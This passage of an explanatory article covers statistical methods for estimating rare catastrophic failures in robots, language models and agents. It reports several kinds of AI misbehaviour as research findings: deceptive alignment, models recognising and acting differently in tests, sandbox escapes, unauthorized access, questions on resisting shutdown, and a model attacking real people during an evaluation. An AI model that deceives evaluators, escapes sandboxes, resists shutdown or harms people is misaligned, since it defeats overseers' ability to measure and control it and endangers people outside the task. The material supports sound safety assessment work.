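| Hopper (speed limit) | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
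| Ant (speed limit) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d (speed limit) | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 88 | 468 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

Every training run met the tail limit on the first three tasks, and four out of five did on Walker2d. The choice of method does not seem to matter much. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, versions without the tail penalty or without the extra exploration also stayed within the limit. An ordinary multiplier method did too, in single runs with a mean-cost budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25.

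Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the tail cost when safe episodes are common and well rewarded. In 200 further episodes per policy, every HalfCheetah episode was within the cost budget and most earned a reward close to 2,900. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned high rewards, but only 7 percent of episodes were safe. The evidence is only a correlation, because the successes were all on speed-limit tasks and the failures all on navigation tasks.

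They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run per setting, and no setting met the tail limit. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with 1 hazard, 82 with 4, 177 with 8 and 397 with 16. With 2 hazards, 94 percent of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth still averaged 116.

Even the successful results are weak evidence about rare disasters. The worst tenth of episodes consists of fairly common events, while a disaster with a probability of 0.00001 per episode would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a test of 100 episodes. A perfect score on 100 episodes also does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit on its worst tenth. Speed-limit episodes last at most 1,000 steps and cost at most 1 per step, so an episode can cost at most 1,000. By the rule of three, 100 episodes without any cost are compatible with a 3 percent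 chance of an episode that costs 1,000. The worst tenth would then average about 300, or twelve times the budget.

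## Rare failures of language models and agents

A language model can also be a policy. It receives a text, such as a user's question, and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. An agent is a language model that also acts, for example by running code or moving files. Here, an episode is one query and its answer, or one complete run of the agent.

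Rare failures are harder to measure in language models than in the warehouse robot. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Widely used models also answer billions of queries a day. At a billion a day, the robot's failure probability of 0.00001 would mean 10,000 failures daily. Reducing that to about one a day requires a failure probability of one in a billion. By the rule of three, confirming that probability through plain testing would take 3 billion answers without a failure.

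### Rare queries and rare answers

Suppose the warehouse installs an assistant, a language model that turns written orders into instructions for the robots. In 1 order out of 100,000, its instructions bring down a rack. This could happen in two ways:

- A *brittle* assistant always gives the disastrous instruction for certain wordings, which occur in 1 order out of 100,000.
- An *erratic* assistant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving it for any order.

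Let f(x) be the probability of failure on query x. The failure probability p is the average of f(x) over queries as they occur in use. For the brittle assistant, f(x) is 1 for a few orders and 0 for the rest, while for the erratic one it is 0.00001 for every order.

A test that runs each order once cannot distinguish the two assistants. Running a single order 300,000 times would expose the erratic assistant with 95 percent probability but almost never expose the brittle one. If the program always chose the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the erratic assistant would probably stop failing, while the brittle one would fail as often as before.

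The difference also matters for importance weights, which require the probability of each test case occurring in use. Engineers can calculate this exactly for random answers, because the model outputs the probability of every token. For queries, they can only estimate the probability that a user sends a particular text, much as the warehouse engineers had to estimate how often the ramp is wet.

### Rare inputs

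Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided this problem by specifying the input distribution. They used eight distributions, each with tokens drawn independently, for instance from the words in English text or the symbols in Python code. Their models always output the most probable next token, so only the input was random. The rare event was that a model output one particular token. These events were harmless and had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

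To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They limited each estimation method to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that few calls, plain sampling would usually give an estimate of zero. The models were very small transformers (the kind of neural network used in most language models) with one, two or four layers.

Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, looks for inputs that lead to the target token. One version makes an input token more likely if it tends to raise the model's score for the target. It treats each position separately, so it can miss a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match. Another version changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours high-scoring inputs, so it can find such combinations.

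Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of the target without needing to find an input that leads to it. The method runs ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) or to the final scores, and calculates the probability from that distribution. The better of two versions splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The estimate is unbiased only if the two parts are independent.

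They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The average scores were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve fitted to scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
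| Extrapolation, recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, but its estimates were still rough. A score of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The recombination method improved when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, but it remained worse than importance sampling, so its main weakness was the assumption of independence.

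These scores also make the methods look better than they would be in practice. The score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in deployment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

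Parulekar and Liu designed a family of scores that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The penalty for an estimate ten times too low can be set equal to the penalty for one ten times too high, or nearly five times as large, as in Wu and Hilton's score.

They used these scores to test a new method, which applies multilevel splitting to activations. Its severity score is the gap between the model's score for the target and its score for the best competing token. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When the same estimates were scored with the heavier penalty for underestimates, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

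A safety team might reasonably prefer the heavier penalty, since an overestimate causes a false alarm while an underestimate can let a dangerous model through. But nobody chose the size of this upward bias, which comes at least partly from treating dependent activations as independent. On another model, the same mistake could make the estimate too low.

Splitting may find activations that no text could produce, because it explores a distribution fitted to the activations. The true values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48 percent. Neither study used models with more than four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that their findings remain untested on models of modern size.

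### Rare answers to the same query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed query were harmful. They used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without adding tricks to get around the model's safety training. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. The five models had between about 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

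| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try with the most probable tokens | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 percent | 99.5 percent |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 percent | 74.0 percent |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 percent | 63.9 percent |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 percent | 27.1 percent |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 percent | 17.9 percent |

The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. With few tries per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but it gave them to more queries once each had over 1,000 tries.

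With this many tries, even a very accurate grader could distort the results. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to 63 percent of the queries. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9 percent, which suggests that the grader was more accurate than that. If false alarms were equally likely for every query, the grader wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of that model's harmless answers. Even that error rate would be too high for measuring a failure probability of one in a million.

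Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed, drawing answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest at these low probabilities, because the plain estimates used 10,000 samples per query, which would include only about one harmful answer.

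They also found that rewording a query, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use for predicting how the model responds to users who ask for the same thing in different words.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) also uses an altered copy of the model as the proposal, but estimates the probabilities of much rarer events. It tests the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates for hundreds of events takes a great deal of sampling.

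The largest verified gains were for the simplest family of events, which concern whether particular tokens appear in the output. For those with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. On the smaller model, it then needed only 128 samples per estimate, and for events rarer than 10⁻⁷, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. An estimate for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ could therefore be as low as 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ or as high as 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. At a billion queries a day, those estimates would correspond to one failure every two days and 160 failures a day, respectively.

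The two methods also need different information. Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to construct their copy, which may be hard to find if the behaviour is very rare. The newer method needs a smooth score that guides the copy towards the event, instead of examples of it. Such a score is easy to write for the appearance of a token, but much harder to write for an agent that deletes important data through a combination of individually harmless commands.

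Importance sampling is also harder for long agent runs, because the weights multiply over every token, as they do over the steps of a long simulated episode. Both studies measured events in generated text, so their gains may not carry over to agents that act over many steps.

### Forecasting from a test to a deployment

An estimate for one query still has to be extended to the millions of queries that users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose doing this by measuring f(x), which they call the elicitation probability, for a few hundred or a thousand test queries. They then use extreme value theory to forecast the highest f(x) among many more queries.

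They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln f),

which rises as f rises. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is the exponential tail of the threshold theorem, with a shape parameter of 0. The highest score among n queries is roughly the one that a share 1/n of all queries exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives

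ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, use it to calculate ψ(n) for a larger n, and convert the result back to a probability with f = exp(−exp(−ψ)). In effect, they assume that −ln f for the worst query shrinks by the same factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives −ln f = 14 for the worst of 100 queries and 10 for the worst of 1,000. Each tenfold increase then multiplies −ln f by 10/14:

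| Number of queries | −ln f for the worst query | Probability that the worst query produces a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 0.0000008 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

So 1,000 queries that have probably never produced a failure can still be enough to predict a query that fails 3 percent of the time. However, the forecast is sensitive to the fit. If −ln f for the worst of 1,000 queries were 9 instead of 10, the forecast for a million queries would be about 9 percent; if it were 11, the forecast would be about 0.5 percent.

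Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

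The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72 percent of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer, because the model can compute it in a single pass. Real answers can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked whether they contained a key term. The highest probabilities again often followed the expected line, but with more noise.

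Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that an agent might face. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many sets of standing instructions, such as a role in sales or medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions about actions like resisting a shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast is most useful. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended situations.

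Even if no single query is likely to cause a failure, a deployment can be almost certain to include one. If the queries are x₁ to x_n and each gets one answer, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f(x₁)) × (1 − f(x₂)) × … × (1 − f(x_n)).

The worst query for the erratic warehouse assistant has a failure probability of only 0.00001, but the chance of at least one fallen rack over 300,000 orders is 95 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall risk and found that it could be high even when each query had a low probability of causing a failure.

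The method would fail on the brittle assistant. A test of 1,000 orders has a 99 percent chance of containing none of the faulty wordings, in which case f would be zero for every order, leaving no tail to extrapolate. The method works when dangerous queries are more extreme versions of the test queries, just as extreme value theory worked in the warehouse only if racks tilted before they fell.

The forecasting method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Data from earlier use can help satisfy this assumption, but attackers adapt their queries to the model, and users find new uses for it. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

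### Estimating without an example of failure

An estimate based on sampled failures is zero if the sampler never finds a failure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) that methods of this kind cannot show that a model will never behave catastrophically, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If the failure is outputting one particular string, finding an input that causes it is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But someone who knows how the function works can treat its output as random and estimate the probability at about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without running it.

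The center is particularly concerned about *deceptive alignment*, in which a harmful model pretends to be harmless during testing. Testers might never find an input on which it misbehaves, but it would probably mistake a test for real use once in a while. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour would be tiny, but much higher than that of a harmless model, which is very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by accident. Even a rough estimate could reveal the difference, as long as it did not depend on finding one of the mistakes.

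The argument assumes a detector that can recognise catastrophic actions. If the detector could never recognise some of them, and the model could identify which, the model could choose those actions and the estimate would still be low. The center acknowledges this and does not yet know how to build a good enough detector.

It proposes estimating the probability from the network's internal calculations. If the detector is also a neural network, the model and detector together form one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The estimate then proceeds layer by layer:

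1. Describe the inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Calculate an approximate distribution for the activations after the first layer.
3. Use that distribution to approximate the next one, and continue to the last layer, which gives the probability of a 1.

Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal quantities are all large at once. If each is large 1 percent of the time and they are independent, the probability of a report is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

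The quantities may not be independent, however, which is one of two reasons the center calls the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function that is true for half of all inputs, and the next layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, but a layer-by-layer estimate treats the answers as independent coin flips and gives a 50 percent chance of agreement. If a catastrophe required 20 such checks on different functions to succeed, it would happen every time, but its estimated probability would be about one in a million.

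The other flaw is that the approximate distributions may include combinations of activations that no input can produce, so the estimate can predict events that never happen. Excluding those combinations would mean that every nonzero estimate corresponds to some real catastrophic input, and the method could no longer assign a reasonable probability to a failure that nobody can find. The center suggests tracking only summary properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, without requiring them to fit any actual distribution.

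The choice of inputs also remains a problem, because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that the testers cannot imagine or imitate. An estimate over their inputs would not cover those situations.

In 2024, the center's methods, a line of work that also produced the recombination method in Wu and Hilton's experiments, had not yet outperformed importance sampling. The center has since concentrated on the narrower goal of estimating averages over a network's inputs more efficiently than random sampling does. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal as the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that a method that works from the structure of the system can estimate anything that random sampling can, and at least as well.

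Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for one kind of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The weights in these networks were random, as they are before training. Without running the network on any input, the method tracks the averages and correlations of the activations through the layers, with higher-order corrections for how far they depart from a bell curve.

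For a fixed number of layers and under certain technical conditions, the method provably reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of values in each layer). In networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

The gains were larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. Their method had a relative error of less than 30 percent for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. Plain sampling would need about 6.3 million samples for the same accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times the computation.

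The method gets worse as networks get deeper. At this width and with eight hidden layers, the versions with the most detailed corrections did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling because the program is not optimised for the hardware.

The method's biggest limitation is that it requires random weights. Training creates patterns in a network that the method does not track, and these patterns could be what makes a model dangerous. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the estimate after each small change to the weights during training, so that it accounts for the patterns as they form. The center expects this to be much harder. In June 2026, it announced a contest to improve its estimates, with at least $100,000 in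 prizes, but the contest also uses random networks.

If the approach worked for trained networks, it could also help with training. Ordinary training cannot correct for a disaster that never appears in a batch, but a program could adjust the weights to reduce an estimate calculated from them. Wu and colleagues tried a basic version by training a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 network. It worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random as the network learned.

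## Checking an estimate and deciding whether to deploy

Many methods for estimating rare failures can produce an estimate that is far too low with a small error margin. For example, the warehouse engineers' wet-ramp test missed the failures caused by low sun and gave an estimate for p of 0.000004 instead of 0.00001. Four checks can catch such mistakes, though each can miss some.

### Four checks

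The engineers should first repeat the whole procedure, preferably with different people, and compare the estimates. Each repeat includes a new search for hazards, a new proposal distribution and new episodes. The check fails if the estimates vary much more than the reported standard error implies. If the standard error is correct, the standard deviation of ten estimates exceeds 1.4 times that error only about 5 percent of the time.

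If the engineers repeat only the sampling, the wet-ramp test will usually pass, because nearly every run misses the sun. Corso and colleagues' pendulum runs also gave consistent but wrong results.

The comparison also needs error margins that account for related episodes. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents, derives many test cases from 76 source tasks. To calculate its error margins, it draws 76 tasks at random with replacement, includes every case from each task drawn, and repeats this 5,000 times. Resampling individual cases would ignore the similarity between cases from the same task and probably make the margins too narrow.

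The next check is to apply the method to an event whose rate is known. Suppose racks tilt past a certain angle in 1 episode in 1,000. A plain sample of 100,000 episodes gives that rate to within about 10 percent, and the engineers can compare it with their method's estimate. A gap much larger than the combined error margins means the method has failed. Deliberately planted failures can serve the same purpose. But the known event has to come about in the same way as the catastrophe, so a test on tilting racks doesn't show whether the method works for the accidents in low sun.

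Engineers can also run plain sampling alongside the method and check whether it produces more catastrophes than they would expect from the estimate. If p were 0.000004, as estimated, a plain sample of 10,000 episodes would contain a catastrophe only 4 percent of the time, so even one would be strong evidence against the estimate. But at the true p of 0.00001, such a sample contains a catastrophe only 10 percent of the time. A million episodes would contain an average of 4 catastrophes if the estimate were correct, but the true average is 10. If the engineers reject the estimate when they see nine or more, they detect this error two thirds of the time and would reject a correct estimate 2 percent of the time. However, a million episodes are also enough to test the expected-cost limit directly, so a smaller plain sample is mainly useful for catching large errors.

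The last check is to compare methods that fail for different reasons. Again, a gap larger than the combined error margins is a sign of failure. Splitting based on the rack's tilt would agree with the wet-ramp test, because both miss accidents caused by sunlight. Splitting based on the robot's distance from the rack, in a simulator that varies the light, could find both kinds of accident. If two estimates disagree, the higher one is usually the better guide, since missing a failure region makes an estimate too low.

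Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that no single model for predicting software failures is accurate in all circumstances. Engineers can learn which models to trust by comparing their predictions with later failures, but catastrophes are too rare for this. They also cite experiments in which different teams wrote the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Separate estimates of p could miss the same failures for the same reason.

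### Errors that more sampling cannot remove

A simulator never draws situations exactly as they occur in use. Suppose that no event's probability in the simulator differs from its real probability by more than 0.001. Then

real p ≤ simulated p + 0.001.

A simulated failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000 therefore guarantees only that the real probability is below about 1 in 1,000. It could be that high if the simulator omits a situation that occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes and always makes the robot fail. To show from real logs that omitted situations occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 episodes, the engineers would need about 3 million logged episodes without one.

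A relative error of 0.1 percent in the simulator's probability for every situation is harmless, because p is then also within 0.1 percent of its correct value. But nobody can verify that the simulator is this accurate for situations that hardly ever occur.

The program that detects failures adds its own errors to the estimate. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 harmless episode in 10,000, and the true failure probability is one in a million. Ten million episodes then contain about 10 disasters and 1,000 false alarms, so about 99 percent of the flags are false. Running more episodes doesn't help, because the share flagged stays about a hundred times the true failure rate. To subtract the false alarms, the engineers would have to know the false alarm rate to well within 1 percent. Measuring it even to 1 percent takes about 10,000 false alarms, or 100 million harmless episodes, so it is easier to review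 the 1,010 flagged episodes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes such a review on a large scale, a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Finding all four is encouraging, but a detector that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 6 percent of the time. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts that contained one of them.

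All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often models get into comparable situations, so dividing 4 by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of it.

Some outcomes are hard to classify even in hindsight. If a safety monitor makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that an assessor then has to reconstruct that, often with a simulation that may be wrong.

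Retraining also invalidates earlier test results. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary software, where a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time without a failure. Old episodes can still count if there is good reason to believe that the new version is no worse, but that reason has to come from outside the test record.

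### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, broke out of closed test environments less often. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and found signs in 43 percent of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32 to 36 percent. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

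If the model behaved perfectly in those 43 percent of cases and normally in the rest, its real failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one, which is a small error for rare-event estimation. But if it recognised exactly the tests it would otherwise fail, the measured rate would be zero whatever the real rate was. Reading the model's written reasoning may not show whether it recognised a test, because Anthropic found that the earlier Mythos 5 did not always put such awareness into words. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

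A failure is not harmless just because the model showed signs of thinking it was being tested. During one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

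### From a rate to a number of disasters

Whether a failure probability p is acceptable depends on how often the policy will run. If p is one in a million, ten million episodes produce ten disasters on average, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. For a 95 percent chance of no disaster in ten million episodes, p has to be below about 1 in 195 million. By the 3/n rule, verifying that requires about 584 million episodes without a disaster, 58 times the planned use.

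Similar arithmetic underlies aviation's best-known limit, which allows a critical system less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from one such system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western aviation regulators accept evidence of good development practice and do not require statistical proof that software meets this limit. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent evidence, including statistical tests.

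### What a clean record implies

Bayesian inference can turn a clean record directly into the chance of staying clean. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses beliefs about p before the test. A uniform prior treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean episodes, the probability that the next m are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of staying clean while total exposure doubles. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for hours of operation. With no prior knowledge, a system must run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of surviving another billion.

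The uniform prior requires no judgment about how good the robot is, so an optimistic developer cannot influence the result. It also nearly matches the 3/n rule. But it is implausible for a carefully designed robot, because it gives the robot a 50 percent chance of failing in more than half of its episodes and only a 1 in 100,000 chance that p is below 0.00001. After 10,000 clean episodes, it gives the warehouse robot a 50 percent chance of completing another 10,000 cleanly, although the true chance is 90 percent.

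Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, such as 90 percent confidence that p is below some engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. If the requirement is that p be at most b, the least favourable prior for a clean record puts the confident share θ of the probability exactly at ε and the rest just above b. The confidence that p is at most b is then

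θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

To reach confidence c, the engineers need about

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (b − ε)

clean episodes. The expected-cost budget requires p to be at most 0.000003 in the warehouse. If the engineering goal is a hundred times stricter, 95 percent confidence takes:

| Prior confidence that the robot meets the goal | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
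| 90 percent | 250,000 |
| 50 percent | 990,000 |
| 10 percent | 1,730,000 |

The 3/n rule requires 1,000,000. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes the same comparison for driverless cars. To show that a car's rate of fatal accidents is no higher than that of human drivers, assessors need 69 million miles without a death if they start out 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer, and 476 million if they start out only 10 percent confident. The 3/n rule requires 275 million miles.

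The method's supporters argue that ignoring good evidence about a design is wasteful, and that choosing a complete prior for convenience adds assumptions nobody can defend. The objection is that the shorter test is only as reliable as the initial confidence in the design. The dangerous warehouse robot would pass a test of 250,000 episodes about 8 percent of the time, but almost never one of a million. Careful development does not guarantee a low failure rate. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

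Failures in the record can also greatly increase the amount of driving this method requires. Zhao and colleagues consider a car with 43 deaths in its record and a required death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers. The conservative method, starting from 90 percent confidence, needs 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation needs 5 billion.

#### When conservative assumptions mislead

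Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. Suppose the warehouse engineers have 10,000 clean episodes and 90 percent confidence in the goal, and want the expected cost instead of a confidence level. If they reuse the prior above, which puts the doubtful 10 percent just above a failure rate of 0.000003, catastrophes add about 0.3 to the expected cost. The total is 2.3, within the budget of 5. But the least favourable prior for the expected cost puts the doubtful 10 percent near 0.0001. At that rate, catastrophes add substantially to the expected cost, yet a robot would still complete 10,000 episodes without one fairly often. Under this prior, catastrophes add about 4, which brings the total to about 6 and puts the robot over budget.

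Leaving detail out of the log can have a similar effect, leading to a more favourable verdict. Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it misses one danger, and the assessor knows only that its total failure probability is not zero. The least favourable belief is that a good monitor never misses dangers and fails only by intervening needlessly. The miss then proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of later successes can restore confidence. If the log records only "one failure", without saying which kind, the same assessor can get back to 95 percent confidence after enough successes.

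Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much an old version's driving record counts toward a new version. Suppose the old version drove the required 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if it is certainly no worse, 19 million if there is 99 percent confidence that it is no worse, and 170 million if there is 80 percent confidence. The last figure is more than the old version needed from scratch, because nobody has claimed 90 percent confidence in the new version's own design.

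All these counts assume independent episodes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes this assumption by adding a separate probability that one failure immediately follows another.

### Acting without a usable estimate

If no estimate passes the checks, the owners can limit the largest possible loss, expand the robot's use in stages, or decide not to deploy it.

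Suppose the warehouse puts nets across the racks and keeps people out of the aisles while the robot is moving, so an accident costs at most 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. The failure probability is still 0.00001.

| Limit | True value before | True value with the cap | Clean episodes needed before | Clean episodes needed with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cost above 5, at most 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
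| Expected cost, at most 5 | about 12 | about 2.1 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| CVaR of the worst 1 percent, at most 5 | about 1,004 | about 14 | 300,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The original batch of 10,000 clean episodes is now just enough to verify the expected cost. The robot still fails the CVaR limit, and meeting it would require a cap of about 1,000. The cap has to limit the damage itself, not just the recorded cost, and it has to work reliably. If people are in the aisle in 1 accident out of 100, and such an accident costs 1,000,000, the CVaR rises to about 24.

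UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) applies the same principle to AI tests, saying they must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. After the attack by Mythos 5, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing after restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they ran and reviewing their design. The institute can take all these measures without knowing how often a model will attempt an attack.

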